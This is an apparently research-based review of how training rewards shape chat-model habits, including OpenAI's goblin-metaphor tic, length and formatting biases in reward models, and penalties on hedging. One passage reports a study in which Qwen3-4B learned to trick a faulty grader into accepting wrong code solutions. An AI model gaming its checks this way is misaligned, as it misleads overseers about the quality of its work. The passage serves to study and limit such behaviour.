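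The comparison is also observational. Replies that mention goblins are probably more playful in other ways, and the reward was meant to favour playfulness, so it may not have favoured the goblins themselves. OpenAI writes in its summary that "we unknowingly gave particularly high rewards for metaphors with creatures", which would be a preference for the trait itself. But when OpenAI describes how the habit grew, it starts with a reward for playful style and says some of the rewarded examples contained the tic. In that case, goblins could have become more common only because they accompanied playfulness.

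A paired rewrite test could distinguish a reward for creatures from a reward for jokes, if the rewrite removed the creature but kept the joke. Replacing "a goblin in the cache is eating your updates" with "the cache is out of date" removes both, so a lower score could reflect either. Replacing it with "the cache is living in last Tuesday" keeps the joke. If the score still fell, the reward would favour creatures. OpenAI does not report a test of this kind.

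OpenAI's account also does not explain why the reward favoured these words. Before it was published, the writer Scott Alexander guessed that a couple of human raters had liked goblin imagery and that training had exaggerated their approval. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes his guess among several theories. OpenAI's findings fit the idea that training exaggerated a preference, but the company does not say whether the Nerdy reward came from human raters or from a judge model. A judge model given a description of a playful, nerdy mentor might have scored goblin imagery highly even if no rater had approved of it.

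### How the habit spread beyond Nerdy

OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. The formula given earlier for a trait's change under optimal training predicts that goblin metaphors would not spread to other prompts. It assumes that training can adjust the replies to each prompt separately, so the rate of goblins should stay the same wherever the reward does not depend on them, directly or through something that accompanies them. But a real model uses the same weights for every prompt, so an update that makes "goblin" more likely after the Nerdy prompt can also make it more likely after others.

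To check for this, OpenAI tracked creature words during training with and without the Nerdy prompt. As mentions rose with the prompt, they rose by nearly the same proportion without it. For example, if mentions per 10,000 replies had doubled from 30 to 60 with the prompt, they would have gone from 10 to about 20 without it. OpenAI concluded that the wider habit probably came from transfer, meaning that the model carried what it learned under the Nerdy prompt over to other replies.

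Parallel growth would have kept the ratio between the two rates constant, but PC Gamer's figures show mentions rising about 40-fold under Nerdy and only 1.6-fold under the default personality. OpenAI doesn't explain this difference. Perhaps the parallel rise covered only one part of training, or later training reduced the habit in default replies. Either way, much less of the increase reached default replies in the finished product than the training curves suggest.

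The second route was through SFT data. If OpenAI used some of the high-scoring replies with goblins as SFT examples, as in rejection sampling, the model would learn to mention goblins more often, and its replies would supply more such examples. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the SFT data for GPT-5.5. It does not say how many of these came from Nerdy training, or whether they still included the Nerdy prompt. An example without the prompt would train the model to mention goblins in ordinary replies.

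This loop explains how GPT-5.5 could mention goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did without the Nerdy personality, even though OpenAI never offered that personality with GPT-5.5. OpenAI had started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause, so the creature-filled examples were still in the data. The Nerdy reward may also have been active during part of that training, and OpenAI does not separate the two effects.

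The loop also complicates the rate check, which compares a model before and after reinforcement learning. If GPT-5.5 already mentioned goblins after SFT, someone who examined only that model would blame the SFT examples. That would be correct for GPT-5.5, but the examples may have contained goblins because of a reward used on an earlier model. To find that reward, the investigator would have to trace the data back through earlier releases.

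### Experiments on spread in small models

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, tested when a habit learned under one system prompt spreads to others. They used SFT to teach Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B to mention goblins, training a separate copy under each of 15 system prompts, and did the same for three other habits. They measured confinement by subtracting the average rate of the habit under other prompts from its rate under the training prompt:

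narrowness = rate under the training prompt − average rate under other prompts

Narrowness is the percentage of replies showing the habit under the training prompt minus the percentage under other prompts, so a large value means that the habit stayed mostly with the training prompt. When the researchers trained Qwen3-4B to mention goblins under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", it mentioned them in 56.0 per cent of replies with that prompt and 39.4 per cent with others, a narrowness of 16.6 points. When they trained it under a playful mentor prompt, which was much closer to OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, the habit hardly spread, and narrowness was 61.9 points.

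Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to how close each prompt is to the model's default persona, the way it behaves with no special instructions. Before training, they ran the same 10,000 web texts through the model under each prompt, averaged its internal activity just before it would reply, and measured how far this average was from the default. Habits learned under more distant prompts tended to stay more confined to those prompts, with average correlations of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama.

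Earlier training could remove this confinement. When the researchers taught the model to mention goblins with no system prompt, then continued the goblin training under one of three other prompts, average narrowness fell from 63.5 to 4.8 points. The drop is unsurprising because the first stage had already taught the habit as default behaviour, but OpenAI's loop could have had the same effect if creature-filled replies became ordinary SFT examples. In these small models, goblins spread widely after SFT on examples without a system prompt, but not after SFT under a playful prompt alone.

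Reinforcement learning may spread habits more easily. In a separate experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a faulty grader that the model could trick into accepting wrong solutions. After training under a single programmer prompt, the model cheated in 49.8 per cent of replies with that prompt, 41.8 per cent with no system prompt, and 53.6 per cent with a prompt that forbade cheating. The researchers did not use this method to train a model to mention goblins, so it is unclear how far a habit of mentioning creatures would spread if it were rewarded under a playful prompt.

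They also tried to limit the spread by adding a penalty when the model's replies without a system prompt moved away from those of the original model. When the goblin habit was trained under the helpful-assistant prompt, the penalty cut its rate under other prompts from 39.4 to 4.5 per cent, while the rate under the training prompt rose slightly. In the programming experiment, the penalty cut cheating to at most 0.2 per cent under every prompt, including the training prompt, and kept most of the gain in accuracy. Using the penalty on a personality might therefore also weaken the style the reward was meant to teach.

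### What OpenAI's evidence leaves open

Of the four checks described earlier, OpenAI comes closest to completing the rate check, because it tracked how often creature words appeared during training with and without the Nerdy prompt. It reports no paired rewrites. The size check requires the average difference in reward and the strength of the optimisation, and OpenAI gives neither.

OpenAI attributes the fall in GPT-5.4 Thinking's goblin mentions after March 2026 to the withdrawal of the Nerdy personality in the middle of that month. This removed a system prompt but did not change the model, so the fall is not a test of retraining. If former Nerdy users had then received goblin mentions at the same rate as everyone else, total mentions would have fallen by about 66 per cent without any change in training. The fall confirms that the model mentioned goblins more often with the Nerdy prompt,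 but not that the reward taught it to.

OpenAI later removed the reward that favoured goblins and also filtered training data containing creature words, so if a later model mentioned goblins less, it would be unclear which change was responsible. OpenAI could separate their effects by training two copies of the model from the same checkpoint, one with the original Nerdy reward and the other with a version that still rewards playfulness but no longer favours creatures. If goblin mentions increased only in the first copy, both with and without the Nerdy prompt, that would confirm that the reward was the cause and show how far its effect spread. Repeating both runs from a checkpoint trained on filtered SFT data would measure how much the loop contributed. OpenAI does not appear to have published such a comparison since April.

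### Outside tests and criticism

Users noticed the creatures in GPT-5.4 before an instruction against them in Codex became public. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that OpenAI had posted the system prompt on GitHub earlier that week, and that the prompt included the ban twice. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* prints the full instruction, which allows creatures that are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query".

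*Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* describes an attempt to reproduce the habit before OpenAI explained it. The tester asked five GPT models short questions, ten times each. GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" every time it was asked, with no system prompt, for a creature beginning with G. It never mentioned goblins when asked what it would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure. The tester took this as evidence that training on human feedback did not cause the habit. But the habit concerned metaphors, and one-word answers contain none. Ten replies are also too few to rule out an uncommon habit, since a word that appears in one reply in ten will be missing from a set of ten about 35 per cent of the time.

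The operators of Chatbot Arena had better data because their traffic came from models with no instruction against mentioning creatures. In a message quoted in the same post, they confirmed a rise in creature words across GPT models. OpenAI has also published a command that starts Codex without the ban, so outsiders can count how often GPT-5.5 mentions goblins there.

Some critics considered the remedy superficial. PC Gamer called the Codex instruction a "band aid solution" and doubted that OpenAI had dealt with the root cause. *the goblins are the paperclips*, an essay on LessWrong, describes the fix as asking the model nicely. The criticism is fair for GPT-5.5 in Codex, where the instruction hides a habit the model still has, but it leaves out the changes to the reward and the training data, which were meant to prevent the habit in later models. Those changes may still be too narrow, because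 if the Nerdy reward favoured whimsical metaphors in general, filtering out creature words would remove the goblins but another stock image could replace them.

The essay also argues that people noticed this case only because the habit involved one searchable noun, and that the effects of rewards probably spread beyond their intended conditions much more often than anyone notices. It gives no count of other cases, but its point about detection is sound. OpenAI could search its training data for "goblin", but no single word would reveal a change in how confidently a model phrases its answers.

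## Long answers, lists and bold text

By 2020, researchers had noticed that reinforcement learning makes a language model's replies longer. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) traced most of this growth to the reward model. Most researchers had dismissed it as a side effect of proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual training algorithm at the time.

### Training on length alone

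The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three sets of preference pairs. WebGPT has long answers to general questions, labeled by humans. Stack has answers to technical questions from Stack Exchange, with upvotes as labels. In RLCD, a language model wrote both replies in each pair, one of them after being told to be unhelpful.

To separate length from other improvements, they sorted the replies from before and after PPO into groups 20 tokens wide and compared rewards within each group:

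non-length gain = Σ w · (average reward after − average reward before)

The sum runs over the groups, and w is each group's share of all replies. If training only made replies longer, the average reward would rise but the non-length gain would be zero. On WebGPT, the reward rose by 0.82 points, and the non-length gain was 0.02.

They then replaced the reward model with a formula that looks only at length:

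reward = 1 − |length / L − 1|

This reward is highest when the reply has exactly L tokens, a target set separately for each dataset (156 for WebGPT). The win rates below are against the SFT model, with language models simulating human judges.

| Dataset | Average tokens before and after PPO | Share of reward gain not due to length | Win rate, reward model | Win rate, length only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
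| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

Training on length alone did about as well as training on the reward model. The simulated judges may favour long answers, but that can't fully explain the result. On WebGPT, the model trained on length alone averaged 118 tokens, while choosing the longest of eight SFT replies gave longer answers, at 141 tokens, but a win rate of only 48 per cent. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty kept the length-trained model from padding its replies with repetition, so it had to become more descriptive to reach the target length.

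The non-length shares are rough. On WebGPT and Stack, few replies from before and after training had similar lengths, so the comparison within groups uses little data. With a KL coefficient three times as large, the shares were 15 per cent for WebGPT, 57 for Stack and 19 for RLCD. The method also attributes to length the effect of anything that comes with it, such as an extra useful fact, so it shows that long replies earned more reward but not that padding did.

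The preference data only slightly favoured long replies. Always choosing the longer reply would match the label in 56 per cent of WebGPT pairs, 60 per cent of Stack pairs and 63 per cent of RLCD pairs. Yet among replies to the same prompt, the correlation between length and reward was 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.55 for Stack and 0.67 for RLCD. In most training pairs, the reward models gave the two replies similar scores. When one reply scored much higher, it was usually the longer one, even where the label favoured the shorter.

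The researchers also balanced the data, removing pairs until longer and shorter replies won equally often. On Stack, the correlation fell to −0.09. Replies from the policy trained with the new reward model averaged 148 tokens, down from 203 before training, and the judges preferred them to the standard PPO policy's replies 57 per cent of the time. On RLCD, the correlation barely changed, and replies still grew from 59 to 82 tokens. On WebGPT, the balanced reward model was barely better than guessing, and the researchers report no policy results for it. The Stack result is the best evidence here that the reward model's preference for length caused replies to grow. But balancing also shrinks the dataset, so a control that removed as many pairs at random would strengthen the evidence.

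### Preferences for lists and bold text

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) tested how formatting affects models' preferences. For each feature, they took 200 replies that had it, removed it, and had seven models compare the two versions. The table shows how often each model chose the version with the feature, counting ties as half.

| Model | Bold | Lists |
|---|---|---|
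| GPT-4 Turbo (judge) | 89.5% | 75.8% |
| Skywork-Critic (judge) | 99.3% | 88.8% |
| Pairwise-model-Llama-3-8B | 97.0% | 93.5% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% |
| ArmoRM | 98.0% | 50.5% |
| OffsetBias | 77.5% | 84.0% |
| Zephyr (implicit reward from DPO) | 37.5% | 50% or 82% |

The paper gives two different figures for Zephyr on lists. Its other figures for lists are also less certain than those for bold text. Removing bold only requires deleting asterisks, but turning a list into prose requires rewriting sentences, and any damage from the rewriting makes the list look better by comparison.

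To find out how much data it takes to create a preference for bold text or lists, Zhang and colleagues removed every reply with either feature from a preference dataset of at most 71,600 pairs. They then added pairs in which only the preferred reply had the feature being tested. Without the added pairs, the reward model chose the reply with bold text in 57.5 per cent of test pairs and the reply with a list in 51 per cent. When the added pairs made up 0.7 per cent of the data, about 500 pairs or fewer, these figures rose to 88 and 77.5 per cent. When they made up only 0.14 per cent, the figure for lists was 71.5 per cent.

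Nothing else in the data contradicted these additions, because the rest contained no bold text or lists. In an ordinary dataset, other pairs would contradict some of them. But ordinary data can produce the same preference without any additions. When the researchers left the formatted replies in, the reward model chose bold in 89 per cent of test pairs and lists in 92.5 per cent. As with length, a modest imbalance in the data led to a strong preference. In a standard selection from the same source, UltraFeedback, lists appear in 35 per cent of preferred replies and 28 per cent of rejected ones.

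The researchers next used a reward model with both planted preferences to choose replies or to train the model that writes them. In best-of-N with 256 candidates from a finished Llama 3 assistant, the share of winning replies with bold text rose from 42.8 to 51.9 per cent, and the share with lists from 57.1 to 64.4 per cent. These rises are much smaller than the paired tests might suggest. If every candidate had a 43 per cent chance of containing bold text, and bold always won, nearly every winner would contain it. Either the prompt largely determines whether a reply uses bold, or other features of a reply often affect its score more than formatting does.

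Training had a larger effect. In each round of iterative DPO, the chat model writes new replies, the reward model ranks them, and the chat model trains on the rankings. The table shows the shares for a Llama 3 model that began with almost no bold text.

| Stage | Replies with bold | Replies with lists |
|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 0.4% | 27.0% |
| One round of DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% |
| Three rounds of iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% |
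| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% |

Iterative DPO multiplied the odds of bold text by about 99 and the odds of lists by 3.4, although the reward model scored the two features higher about equally often in paired tests (83 per cent for bold and 80 per cent for lists). Bold may have raised the score by a larger amount, which win rates do not measure. It may also have appeared alongside other features that the reward model scored highly.

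In a separate experiment on the finished Llama 3 assistant, one round of DPO made bold text and lists more common with all four reward models tested, including a control trained without any formatted replies. Planting a preference for bold increased bold text further, so the planted preference caused only part of the rise in that run.

### Recent reward models and padded answers

Once length bias became a known problem, developers began curating preference data to remove it. Fein and colleagues tested the result with school mathematics problems, where an answer can be lengthened without changing whether it is correct. For each problem, Llama 3.1 8B wrote a correct and an incorrect solution of similar length, averaging 171 and 184 words. It then rewrote the correct one to be at least two to three times longer, averaging 477 words. A reward model that scores answers only on correctness should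 prefer the correct solution equally often at either length.

The table also shows the average correlation between length and reward among 64 replies to the same prompt, first for mathematics and then for general requests.

| Reward model | Chose concise correct answer | Chose padded correct answer | Correlation, mathematics | Correlation, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% | +0.297 | +0.168 |
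| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −0.024 | +0.088 |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −0.005 | +0.065 |
| Allen AI, Llama-based | 81.2% | 56.2% | +0.030 | −0.061 |
| Skywork-V2-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | +0.022 | +0.134 |

The older model could not tell correct from incorrect solutions when they were equally long, but it usually chose the correct one when that one was padded. The four newer models were less likely to choose the correct solution when it was padded. Padding lowered the Allen AI model's accuracy by 25 percentage points, so it often scored a concise wrong answer above a long correct one. Fein and colleagues call this overcorrection and attribute it to the curated training data.

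Some penalty for padding is reasonable, since few people want a school problem explained in 477 words, but this one can outweigh correctness. The padded versions may also contain some new mistakes, because a fairly small model wrote them.

On general prompts, however, three of the four newer models still gave slightly higher scores to longer replies. For Skywork-V2-8B, the correlation of 0.134 between score and length implies that the highest-scoring of 64 replies would be about 0.3 standard deviations longer than average, if both are roughly normally distributed. This effect is small, but repeated training could increase it. It is consistent with the mild preference for longer rewrites that Bharadwaj and colleagues found.

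The claim that reward models make assistants verbose was therefore fair for the models Singhal and colleagues trained in 2023, but we can no longer assume it holds in general.

Older reward models remain in use in research, and training on their scores still lengthens replies. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, used FsfairX to rank replies from a Llama 3 assistant, then trained the assistant on the rankings with DPO, which made its replies 20 per cent longer. When they first subtracted the part of each score that length predicted, the replies were 2 per cent shorter than before training. With another reward model, GRM, the same correction removed only about a third of the growth in length. Like any penalty, the correction does not show what caused the growth.

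### Lists score well on how-to questions

Wang and colleagues measured formatting preferences in Skywork-V2-8B before searching for unknown ones. They used 512 prompts from a broad mixture of datasets and 64 prompts asking how to do an everyday task. Three language models added or removed each feature. The table gives the average change in score when the feature is present, with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

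| Feature | Mixed prompts | How-to prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Bold | +0.39 (±0.09) | +1.04 (±0.17) |
| Lists | +0.02 (±0.14) | +2.30 (±0.28) |
| Italics | −0.60 (±0.10) | −0.74 (±0.17) |

By the Bradley-Terry formula, a difference of 2.30 corresponds to a predicted 91% chance that a rater chooses the list. On mixed prompts, the average difference of 0.02 corresponds to a nearly even split. As with triple spaces, a test on mixed prompts alone would have missed the preference. The 0.02 average probably combines gains on some kinds of request with losses on others, since a broad mixture is likely to include some how-to questions.

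A policy trained on this reward model should learn to use lists for instructions, where many readers would want them. If the policy also used bullet points to answer a question about grief, the reward for lists in how-to replies could explain this only if the habit had spread from one kind of prompt to another, as mentions of goblins did. Testing the reward model on prompts about grief would show whether it gives higher scores to lists there too.

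### Other reasons for long, formatted replies

*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) divides what judges like about a reply into desirability, meaning qualities such as correctness that do not depend on length, and information mass, which tends to grow with length. If raters want information, a reward that favours long replies may partly reflect what they want. People usually chose the shorter version in the paired rewrites described earlier, which supports this explanation.

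Public leaderboards give developers another reason to favour long replies. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes. Replies 2,000 tokens shorter than the competing reply won 20 per cent of the time, while those 2,000 tokens longer won 67 per cent. A developer who uses such votes to choose between versions of a model will tend to release the wordier one, even if the training reward neither favoured nor penalised length.

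Leaderboards now try to correct for this. Chatbot Arena's correction first appeared in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024). Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, explain that it adds style to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ · z)

Here β_A and β_B are the strengths of the two models, z is the difference in style between their replies, and γ is the effect of style on votes. For length, z is the difference in tokens divided by the total, so replies of 20 and 40 tokens count as very different and replies of 500 and 520 as nearly equal. The full version also controls for headers, bold text and lists. With these controls, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Length had by far the largest effect. Arena, the leaderboard's operator, later added controls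 for emojis and tone.

These corrections can move a model several places in a ranking. When Scale AI controlled for length, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first place to fourth and Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to tenth. Controlling for formatting moved OpenAI's o3 from ninth to fifth.

But these controls cannot show whether users prefer length itself or what long replies contain, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. A worked explanation, for example, makes an answer both longer and better. A Scale AI finding about loading time is ambiguous in the same way. Users tended to vote for the reply that took longer to load, which may be because they take a delay as a sign of careful thought or because slower models write better replies.

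Automatic benchmarks have a similar correction. AlpacaEval has a language model compare each reply with a baseline model's reply. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) uses a statistical model of the judge's choices to predict what they would have been if both replies were equally long. This raised the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98, which suggests that the judge had favoured length more than human voters did. The correction is incomplete, since one model's corrected win rate in *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) still varied from 23 to 29 per cent depending on how long the researchers asked its replies to be.

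SFT is a more plausible alternative explanation for lists than for bold text. After SFT, the Llama 3 model that Zhang and colleagues trained already used lists in 27 per cent of replies, but bold text in only 0.4 per cent. Other SFT datasets may contain much more bold text, so this comparison applies only to that model.

A product's system prompt can change the length and formatting of a model's replies without any training. Scale AI noticed that o3 and o4-mini often left out formatting when it used them through the API with default settings. If the same models give neatly formatted replies in a consumer product, the system prompt may be the reason.

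### Which checks each trait meets

The conclusions below apply to open models in experiments. Those about length and lists also draw on the forecasting study described earlier, in which Wang, Zhang and colleagues edited a reward model and compared the results with a placebo run.

| Trait | Rate | Rewrite | Size | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | Met | Met for some reward models, but several recent ones penalise padding in mathematics | Partly met: the covariance predicted the change well, but deleting text did not | Met on Stack, partly on RLCD |
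| Lists | Met | Met on how-to questions, but not on mixed prompts for Skywork-V2-8B | Met for edited reward models | Met for edited reward models |
| Bold text | Met | Met for most reward models tested | Not tested | Met for a planted preference |

The evidence of a direct preference is most consistent for bold text. Six of the seven models that Zhang and colleagues tested favoured it, as did Skywork-V2-8B on both sets of prompts, and the model they followed used almost none before preference training. There is still no prediction of how far an ordinary reward model's preference would raise the rate of bold text.

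The reward is a good explanation for why the chat model uses lists when answering how-to questions. That explanation is unproven for other questions, especially since supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can make lists common before any reward is applied.

Of all the traits that increase during reinforcement learning, length has been documented the longest, but the evidence that the reward directly favours it is the weakest. Much of the increase may come from rewards for information or formatting, and the original version of GRPO makes wrong answers longer regardless of the reward.

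None of these conclusions extends to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Findeis and colleagues found that recent releases of these models differ in answer length and formatting, and the differences are too large for a single explanation.

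## Hedging, disclaimers and refusals

People use "hedging" for several habits of chat assistants. An assistant may express doubt about a fact ("I'm not entirely sure, but I think it was 1912"), add a stock disclaimer ("As an AI, I don't have political opinions"), or turn down a request it treats as risky, often with an apology. An investigator should count these habits separately, because the same reward can make one rarer and another more common, and a combined count might then show no change.

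### Lower scores for uncertain answers

Fein and colleagues tested how the five reward models from their study of padded answers score expressions of doubt. They first set out how a reward model that is capable of a task should rank four kinds of answer:

r(C) ≥ r(C+U) ≥ r(I+U) ≥ r(I)

C is a correct answer, I is an incorrect one, and U is an expression of uncertainty. Expressing uncertainty makes a correct answer slightly less useful but a wrong one less misleading.

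The questions came from four collections covering school mathematics, academic subjects, factual knowledge and assorted reasoning tasks. The direct version of each answer began "The answer is", and the hedged version began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". The two versions differed only in this fixed opening, which makes this a cleaner paired test than one that relies on a language model's rewrites.

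The table gives averages over the four collections. The accuracy for direct answers is calculated from the drop the study reports.

| Reward model | Chose the hedged wrong answer over the direct wrong one | Accuracy, correct answer stated directly | Accuracy, correct answer hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 34% | 50% | 40% |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 5% | 59% | 28% |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B | 13% | 76% | 53% |
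| Allen AI, Llama-based | 26% | 75% | 52% |
| Skywork-V2-8B | 5% | 73% | 46% |

The five models preferred wrong answers without the hedge in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and collection. The exception was the Allen AI model on factual questions, where it chose the hedged wrong answer 62.6 per cent of the time. When the correct answer was hedged and the wrong one was not, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points, and Skywork-V2-8B chose the wrong answer more often than the correct one.

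Some preference for directness is useful, because a reward model that can identify a correct answer should favour the direct version of it. Fein and colleagues therefore checked whether the preference depended on the model's ability to judge the question. It hardly did on mathematics questions, where the four newer models preferred the direct version of a correct answer at least 99.9 per cent of the time when they had ranked the answers correctly, and at least 99.4 per cent of the time when they had not. On factual questions, the preference was weaker when the model had ranked the answers wrongly, and for the Allen AI model it fell from 84.6 to 23.5 per cent.

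The researchers then found the direction in each reward model's internal activity that separated hedged answers from direct ones, and removed it, which almost eliminated the drop in accuracy. All five models still preferred the direct version of a correct answer when they had ranked the answers correctly, but when they had ranked them wrongly, they now preferred the hedged version in 18 of the 20 combinations. The reward models therefore had some information about when doubt was appropriate, but a general penalty on hedging had hidden it.

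These results come from one phrase added to very short answers. A reward model might score a hedge that gives a reason for doubt, such as "historians disagree about the date", differently from "I'm not entirely sure", which gives none. The penalty may also reflect the raters' dislike of uncertain or evasive replies, which showed up in the HH-RLHF data.

### Stated confidence before and after training

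A preference against doubt should make a chat model sound more certain after training. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) compared two models before and after preference training, one trained with PPO and the other with DPO. They asked each model to answer general-knowledge questions and rate its confidence from 0 to 10. The ratings were spread across the scale before preference training, but most were near the top afterwards.

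The researchers then tested whether replies with high confidence ratings received higher rewards. They took replies from RewardBench and added a random confidence rating to each, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). The reward model ArmoRM and the implicit reward of a DPO-trained model both scored the same reply higher with a high rating than with a low one, whether the reply was good or bad. When good replies had low ratings and bad replies had high ones, both ranked the bad reply above the good one much more often than they did without ratings.

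To correct this, Leng and colleagues trained an existing reward model further with this penalty:

loss = −log σ(r(c, high) − r(c, low)) − log σ(r(w, low) − r(w, high))

Here c is the reply raters chose and w is the one they rejected. The first term trains the reward model to prefer high confidence on the chosen reply, and the second trains it to prefer low confidence on the rejected one.

On school mathematics, training the chat model, Llama 3 8B, with the corrected reward model gave an expected calibration error 6.44 points lower than ordinary PPO did, and accuracy was 2.73 points higher. Expected calibration error groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. For example, if a model states 90 per cent confidence on a group of questions and gets 70 per cent right, the gap for that group is 20 points.

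Practice at stating confidence does not explain the improvement. A control run with the same requests for confidence ratings but the original reward model produced a less well calibrated chat model, so the change in the reward mattered. But the corrected reward model preferred low confidence on rejected replies, so the experiment added a new preference as well as removing the old one. Training with a reward model whose scores don't depend on confidence ratings would show how much of the overconfidence the original preference caused.

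A second method leaves the reward model unchanged. It removes the confidence rating from the reply, scores the rest, and adjusts the score:

r = r₀ + 2(r₀ − m)(s − 0.5)

Here r₀ is the score without the rating, m is a running average of recent scores, and s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. If m is 1, a reply with r₀ = 2 ends up with 2.8 if its stated confidence is 0.9, but only 1.4 if it is 0.2. A reply with r₀ = 0 ends up with −0.8 at a confidence of 0.9 and 0.6 at 0.2. This adjustment also improved calibration, but it can only work to the extent that the original scores track the quality of the answers.

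### Rewards that make guessing worthwhile

Overconfidence can also arise without a reward model. Many developers train on tasks with checkable answers, giving one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong one. Answering "I don't know" also earns no points, so guessing can raise the score but never lower it.

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, told 11 leading models of the time that they could decline to answer and that wrong answers would lose them up to 100 points. The models typically declined less than 1 per cent of the time, even though they got more than 10 per cent of the answers wrong.

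The researchers then trained smaller models with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. If p is the chance of being right, answering earns p − λ(1 − p) on average. This is above zero only when p exceeds λ/(1 + λ), so the model should answer when it is more than 50 per cent sure if λ is 1, or more than about 91 per cent if λ is 10.

On logic puzzles, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with λ = 0 almost never declined and got about 15 per cent wrong. With λ = 1, it declined about 60 per cent of the hard puzzles and 10 per cent of the easier ones, and its errors fell below 2 per cent. With λ = 20, it declined everything. In a 4-billion-parameter model trained on competition mathematics, raising λ from 0 to 10 cut wrong answers from 11.4 to 2.75 per cent and raised refusals to guess from almost none to 34 per cent.

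This is strong evidence that the reward can determine how often a model answers "I don't know", because the researchers varied the penalty and kept the other training settings almost the same. But the prompts explicitly offered "I don't know" as an option, so the experiments do not show how often the models would express doubt in ordinary conversation.

There is good evidence that rewards can suppress stated uncertainty in small open models. Stated confidence rises during preference training, several reward models give lower scores to doubtful answers in paired tests, and changing the reward changes the behaviour. The main gap is that these studies do not use the difference in reward between confident and doubtful answers to predict how far stated confidence should rise.

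### Why some assistants still hedge too much

A reward model's preference against doubt cannot by itself explain an assistant that hedges too much, because training on that preference reduces hedging. Suppose 20 per cent of the reference model's replies contain a hedge, and a hedge lowers a reply's reward by one point. With β = 1, training to the optimum would cut the rate to about 8 per cent. If the finished assistant still hedges too often, it may have hedged even more before reinforcement learning, or something else, such as a safety reward or the system prompt, may have increased its hedging.

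Hedges can also become more common because they appear alongside something that earns a higher reward. Suppose half the replies are detailed and half are brief, and a detailed reply scores one point more. Hedges appear in half of the detailed replies and a tenth of the brief ones, and a hedge lowers the score by 0.2 points. With β = 1, training raises the share of replies with a hedge from 30 to about 35 per cent, because it makes detailed replies more common. A paired rewrite test would still correctly show that hedges lower the score.

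Some kinds of hedge may earn a higher score. He and colleagues trained an explainer to propose reasons for a reward model's scores. They listed both "assertive decisiveness" and "credibility through quantified uncertainty" among the suspected biases of RM-Mistral-7B. In their example, a model has scored 68 per cent on a test and should score about 70 per cent after an update. The assertive reply changes "can expect" to "should expect". The reply with quantified uncertainty adds, with roughly 80 to 90 per cent confidence, that the result will stay close to this estimate.

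These preferences are compatible, because including a confidence figure and leaving out a vague hedge both make a reply sound more authoritative. The figure sounds like the result of a calculation, although nothing in the user's question supports it. The prefix Fein and colleagues used weakens the answer without adding information. A reward model can therefore favour precise statements of uncertainty and penalise vague ones. The evidence for this explanation is thin, because He and colleagues drew their list from only 50 pairs of replies.

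The automated search by Wang and colleagues found another hedge that raised scores, a sentence on what would change the assistant's view. Adding it to answers about politics raised Skywork-V2-8B's score by 1.71 to 3.08 points, depending on which model did the rewriting. The judge model showed no clear preference for or against the addition. With such a sentence, the assistant admits that its view could be wrong but also tells the reader what evidence would matter. The same reward model strongly penalised "I'm not entirely sure" on quiz questions, so how it scores doubt seems to depend on the wording, the topic or both.

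An investigator could separate these explanations by testing the same answer with each of four endings of equal length: a vague doubt, a specific reason for doubt, a numerical range and an unrelated sentence. If only the vague doubt scored lower than the unrelated sentence, the reward model would be penalising vagueness rather than uncertainty.

### Stock disclaimers

The best evidence that a reward model favours disclaimers is that Skywork-V2-8B prefers political replies that open with a claim to be objective. The search by Wang and colleagues also found this preference. They tested the opening "As an AI, I provide objective analysis without personal or political bias", which resembles a hedge but expresses no doubt about the answer. A reward model could favour this claim of objectivity and still penalise stated uncertainty.

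Whether a chat model would learn this opening depends on how often it already writes it. In the sample, 0.4 per cent of replies began this way. With a gain of 1.25 points, roughly what the search measured, training to the optimum would raise that share to about 1.4 per cent with β = 1, about 8 per cent with β = 0.4, and nearly 100 per cent with β = 0.1. Real training would probably fall well short of the last figure, because a rare trait spreads slowly at first.

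The replies that Wang and colleagues collected already contained looser disclaimers. When a user asked about a mayor's leadership, one model replied that it was a large language model without personal opinions. The replies came from finished assistants made by several developers, so the disclaimers could have come from SFT examples, earlier rewards or both. This use of Skywork-V2-8B cannot have caused them, because it scored the replies only after the assistants had written them.

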